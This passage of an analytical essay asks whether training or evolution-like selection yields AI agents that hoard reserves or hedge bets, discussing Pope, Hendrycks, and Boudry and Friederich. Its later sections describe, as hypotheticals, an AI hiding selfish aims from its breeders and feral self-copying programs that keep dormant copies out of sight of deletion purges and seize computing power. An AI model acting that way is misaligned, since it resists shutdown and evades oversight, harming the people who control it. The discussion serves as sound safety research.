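Running out of resources can have a stronger effect. For example, an agent might manage a cloud-computing account for 20 days. Each day it can hold back a reserve and earn 1 point, or spend the reserve on extra work and earn 2. If it spends the reserve, there is a 1 in 10 chance that an unexpected bill ends the episode before that day's points count. Otherwise the reserve renews overnight.

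An agent that always holds the reserve earns 20 points. One that always spends it earns about 15.8 on average, although spending has the higher expected return on any single day (1.8 points against 1). The best policy is to hold the reserve for the first 14 days and spend it on the last six, which earns about 22.4. Spending early is worse because the daily chances of survival multiply over the episode, and an agent that is ruined loses all the points it could have earned afterward.

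This is a direct way for gradient training to produce an agent that protects its resources. It is insurance because it works through the agent's own expected score, and it would work the same way if every other episode went perfectly. It also requires unexpected bills during training. If they came once in 100 days instead of once in ten, spending the reserve every day would earn about 36 points, more than holding it would.

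Episode length also matters. In a five-day version of the original job, the agent should spend its reserve from the first day, because it never has enough future reward at stake to justify holding it back. Longer tasks would reward caution for longer. Even then, a reserve raises the score only if it serves the task, and experiments are needed to find out whether a habit of holding one would carry over to other situations.

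### How far does the comparison with evolution reach?

People who compare training with evolution can cite a mathematical result. In the simplest case, an organism produces an exact copy of itself and a slightly mutated one, with mutations equally likely in every direction, and the fitter of the two is more likely to survive. If the mutations are small enough and the environment is fixed, the average surviving mutation points in the direction in which fitness rises fastest. This is because mutations that raise fitness survive more often than those that lower it, while mutations that do neither cancel out on average. Natural selection then behaves like a noisy version of gradient training. The result can extend to larger populations that exchange genes, if mutations do not affect one another's benefits.

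Critics reply that this equivalence is weak. In ordinary gradient training, a random batch of examples can push two weights up or down together every time, and the simplest mutation model does not reproduce that pattern. The size of each step also depends on different things in the two processes. Any method that compares nearby points on a smooth landscape will tend to move along the gradient, because no other direction stands out. These differences may not matter for a broad claim, such as that optimizing for a result need not produce creatures that want it, but they could matter for predicting what a particular network will learn.

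For bet-hedging, the most important assumption is that the environment is fixed, because hedging has no purpose if conditions never vary. In a varying environment, selection on a large population increases the average logarithm of growth, while reinforcement learning increases average reward. Even if both follow their gradients accurately, selection can end at 46 per cent germination and reinforcement learning at 100 per cent.

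Even methods named after evolution do not necessarily hedge. In training by evolution strategies, developers make many copies of a network with small random changes to the weights, score each copy, and move the original towards the changes that scored well. This involves a population and a series of generations, but the basic method adds up the changes in proportion to their scores, so it again favours a high average score across nearby versions of the network. Other evolutionary algorithms keep only the top scorers. If 50 candidates take a certain score of 5 and another 50 each toss a coin for a score of 9 or 1, about 25 of the gamblers will score 9, so an algorithm that keeps the best 20 will almost certainly keep only gamblers.

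Some writers use the analogy between evolution and training to predict a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities abruptly extend to many new areas while the methods that kept it safe stop working. They cite the rapid rise of human civilization as a precedent. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that humans advanced so quickly because culture let them pass on some of what they learned. Nearly everything an animal learns is otherwise lost when it dies. Pope estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while evolution changes the genes only slightly in a generation. Developers do not normally let a system make billions of updates, delete it and then make one small change to its successor, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same jump in AI.

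Pope compares the argument to worrying that new cars will explode because an earlier manufacturer's cars did, when that manufacturer had used landmines as hubcaps. A fact about evolution should change our expectations about AI only if the mechanism behind it also operates in AI development. One reply is that we would have been reassured if humans had turned out to pursue reproduction single-mindedly, so finding that they don't should worry us at least a little. Pope's defenders can answer that an observation is evidence for a general law only if it would have been less likely were the law false.

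Pope's standard suits bet-hedging well, because we understand its mechanism much better than we understand the rise of civilization. Cohen's mathematics predicts dormant seeds wherever lineages multiply and share droughts, whether or not optimizers in general tend to build agents that gather reserves, so we can't learn from dormant seeds whether optimizers have that tendency. The mathematics does suggest two places to look for hedging in AI, logarithmic scores and sets of attempts scored by their best member, and both produce a spread of outputs.

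Selective breeding may be a closer comparison to gradient training than natural selection is, since developers, like breeders, decide what counts as success. Developers also choose the training data. *The Selfish Machine* notes that many dog breeds are meek and obedient because breeders wanted them to be, and that others are aggressive for the same reason. But breeders have to wait for useful variation to appear, whereas an optimizer computes an adjustment to every weight.

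Many grain crops have lost most of the seed dormancy that hedged their wild ancestors against bad years. Farmers sow stored seed and harvest the plants that come up promptly, so a seed that stays dormant contributes nothing to the next crop. The stored seed now serves as the reserve against a bad year. A developer's saved checkpoints protect a model in a similar way and remove the same pressure to hedge.

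The 2026 essay *Fruit of Preterition* applies bet-hedging more directly to neural networks. In its main example, a tribe can live in the Gardens, which multiply it tenfold in 99 generations out of 100 and wipe it out in the other, or on the Heath, where it grows by 10 per cent every generation. After ten generations, a Garden tribe has a 90 per cent chance of being ten billion times its original size. After 500, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving. In the long run, a Heath lineage should evolve ways to stop its members from moving to the Gardens, as if the move were instantly fatal.

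The essay calls this long-sightedness "hyperopia". It argues that random noise can help, because selection cannot remove a trait whose disadvantage is too small relative to the noise. By its rough formula, a trait that reduces an individual's fitness by 0.1 per cent but gives its group a 1 per cent advantage could spread in populations of between 100 and 1,000. In smaller populations, noise would outweigh the advantage to the group, and in larger ones selection would act on the disadvantage to the individual.

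Ordinary reinforcement learning would make the opposite choice and favor the Gardens, because their average reward is 9.9 against the Heath's 1.1 and a score of zero doesn't destroy the network that received it. The essay aims to apply the theory to the circuits inside a network, treating them as members of a coalition, but it describes the comparison so far as an elaborate metaphor and leaves the mathematics for later. A footnote adds that hyperopia is "a property of the optimizer", so the analysis does not bear directly on the motives of a trained system that has goals of its own. Although the essay takes bet-hedging seriously as a model for AI, it does not infer power-seeking from hedging.

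### Selection among AI systems

Even if training contains no lineages, AI systems might form them outside it. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition will subject AI systems to natural selection. According to *The Selfish Machine*, Hendrycks relies on three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, some leave more successors than others, and successors resemble their predecessors. Rival AI products satisfy all three. Since natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, Hendrycks expects it to favour AI systems that preserve themselves and gain power over people.

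In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that dog breeding satisfies the same three conditions. In their view, the argument starts from this minimal definition of natural selection but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the winners. As long as people control which systems get copied, they can select for obedience. Boudry and Friederich add that a domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, since an army could breed one for lethality.

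Boudry and Friederich argue that deception can't explain where a system's selfishness came from. A clever system might see what its breeders wanted and hide its selfishness, but it would already need selfish aims to have a reason to hide them. This is a fair objection to Hendrycks's evolutionary explanation. It is much less reassuring about the danger, because training could produce selfish aims in some other way, and Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that their argument doesn't rule out other disasters involving deception.

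They agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that "go feral" by copying themselves and competing for computing power without human control. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry reports that the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human direction. These three warn that evolving AI could become dangerous well before it reached human-level intelligence. Boudry thinks the ecosystem scenario is further away than they suggest.

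Feral AI would create the conditions for bet-hedging. Suppose each running copy of a program becomes two every week, but in one week out of ten, at random, the authorities delete every running copy and miss the dormant ones. By Cohen's formula, the lineage that grows fastest keeps one copy in five dormant each week. A program whose copies all kept running would be wiped out the first time this happened. An observer who examined any single copy would find no sign of the hedge, because a dormant copy does nothing and a running copy holds no reserve.

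Such programs could still be dangerous to people, because copies that seized more computing power would leave more copies, even if the purges came on a published timetable. Hendrycks's argument depends on competition and inheritance, and would work just as well in a predictable world.
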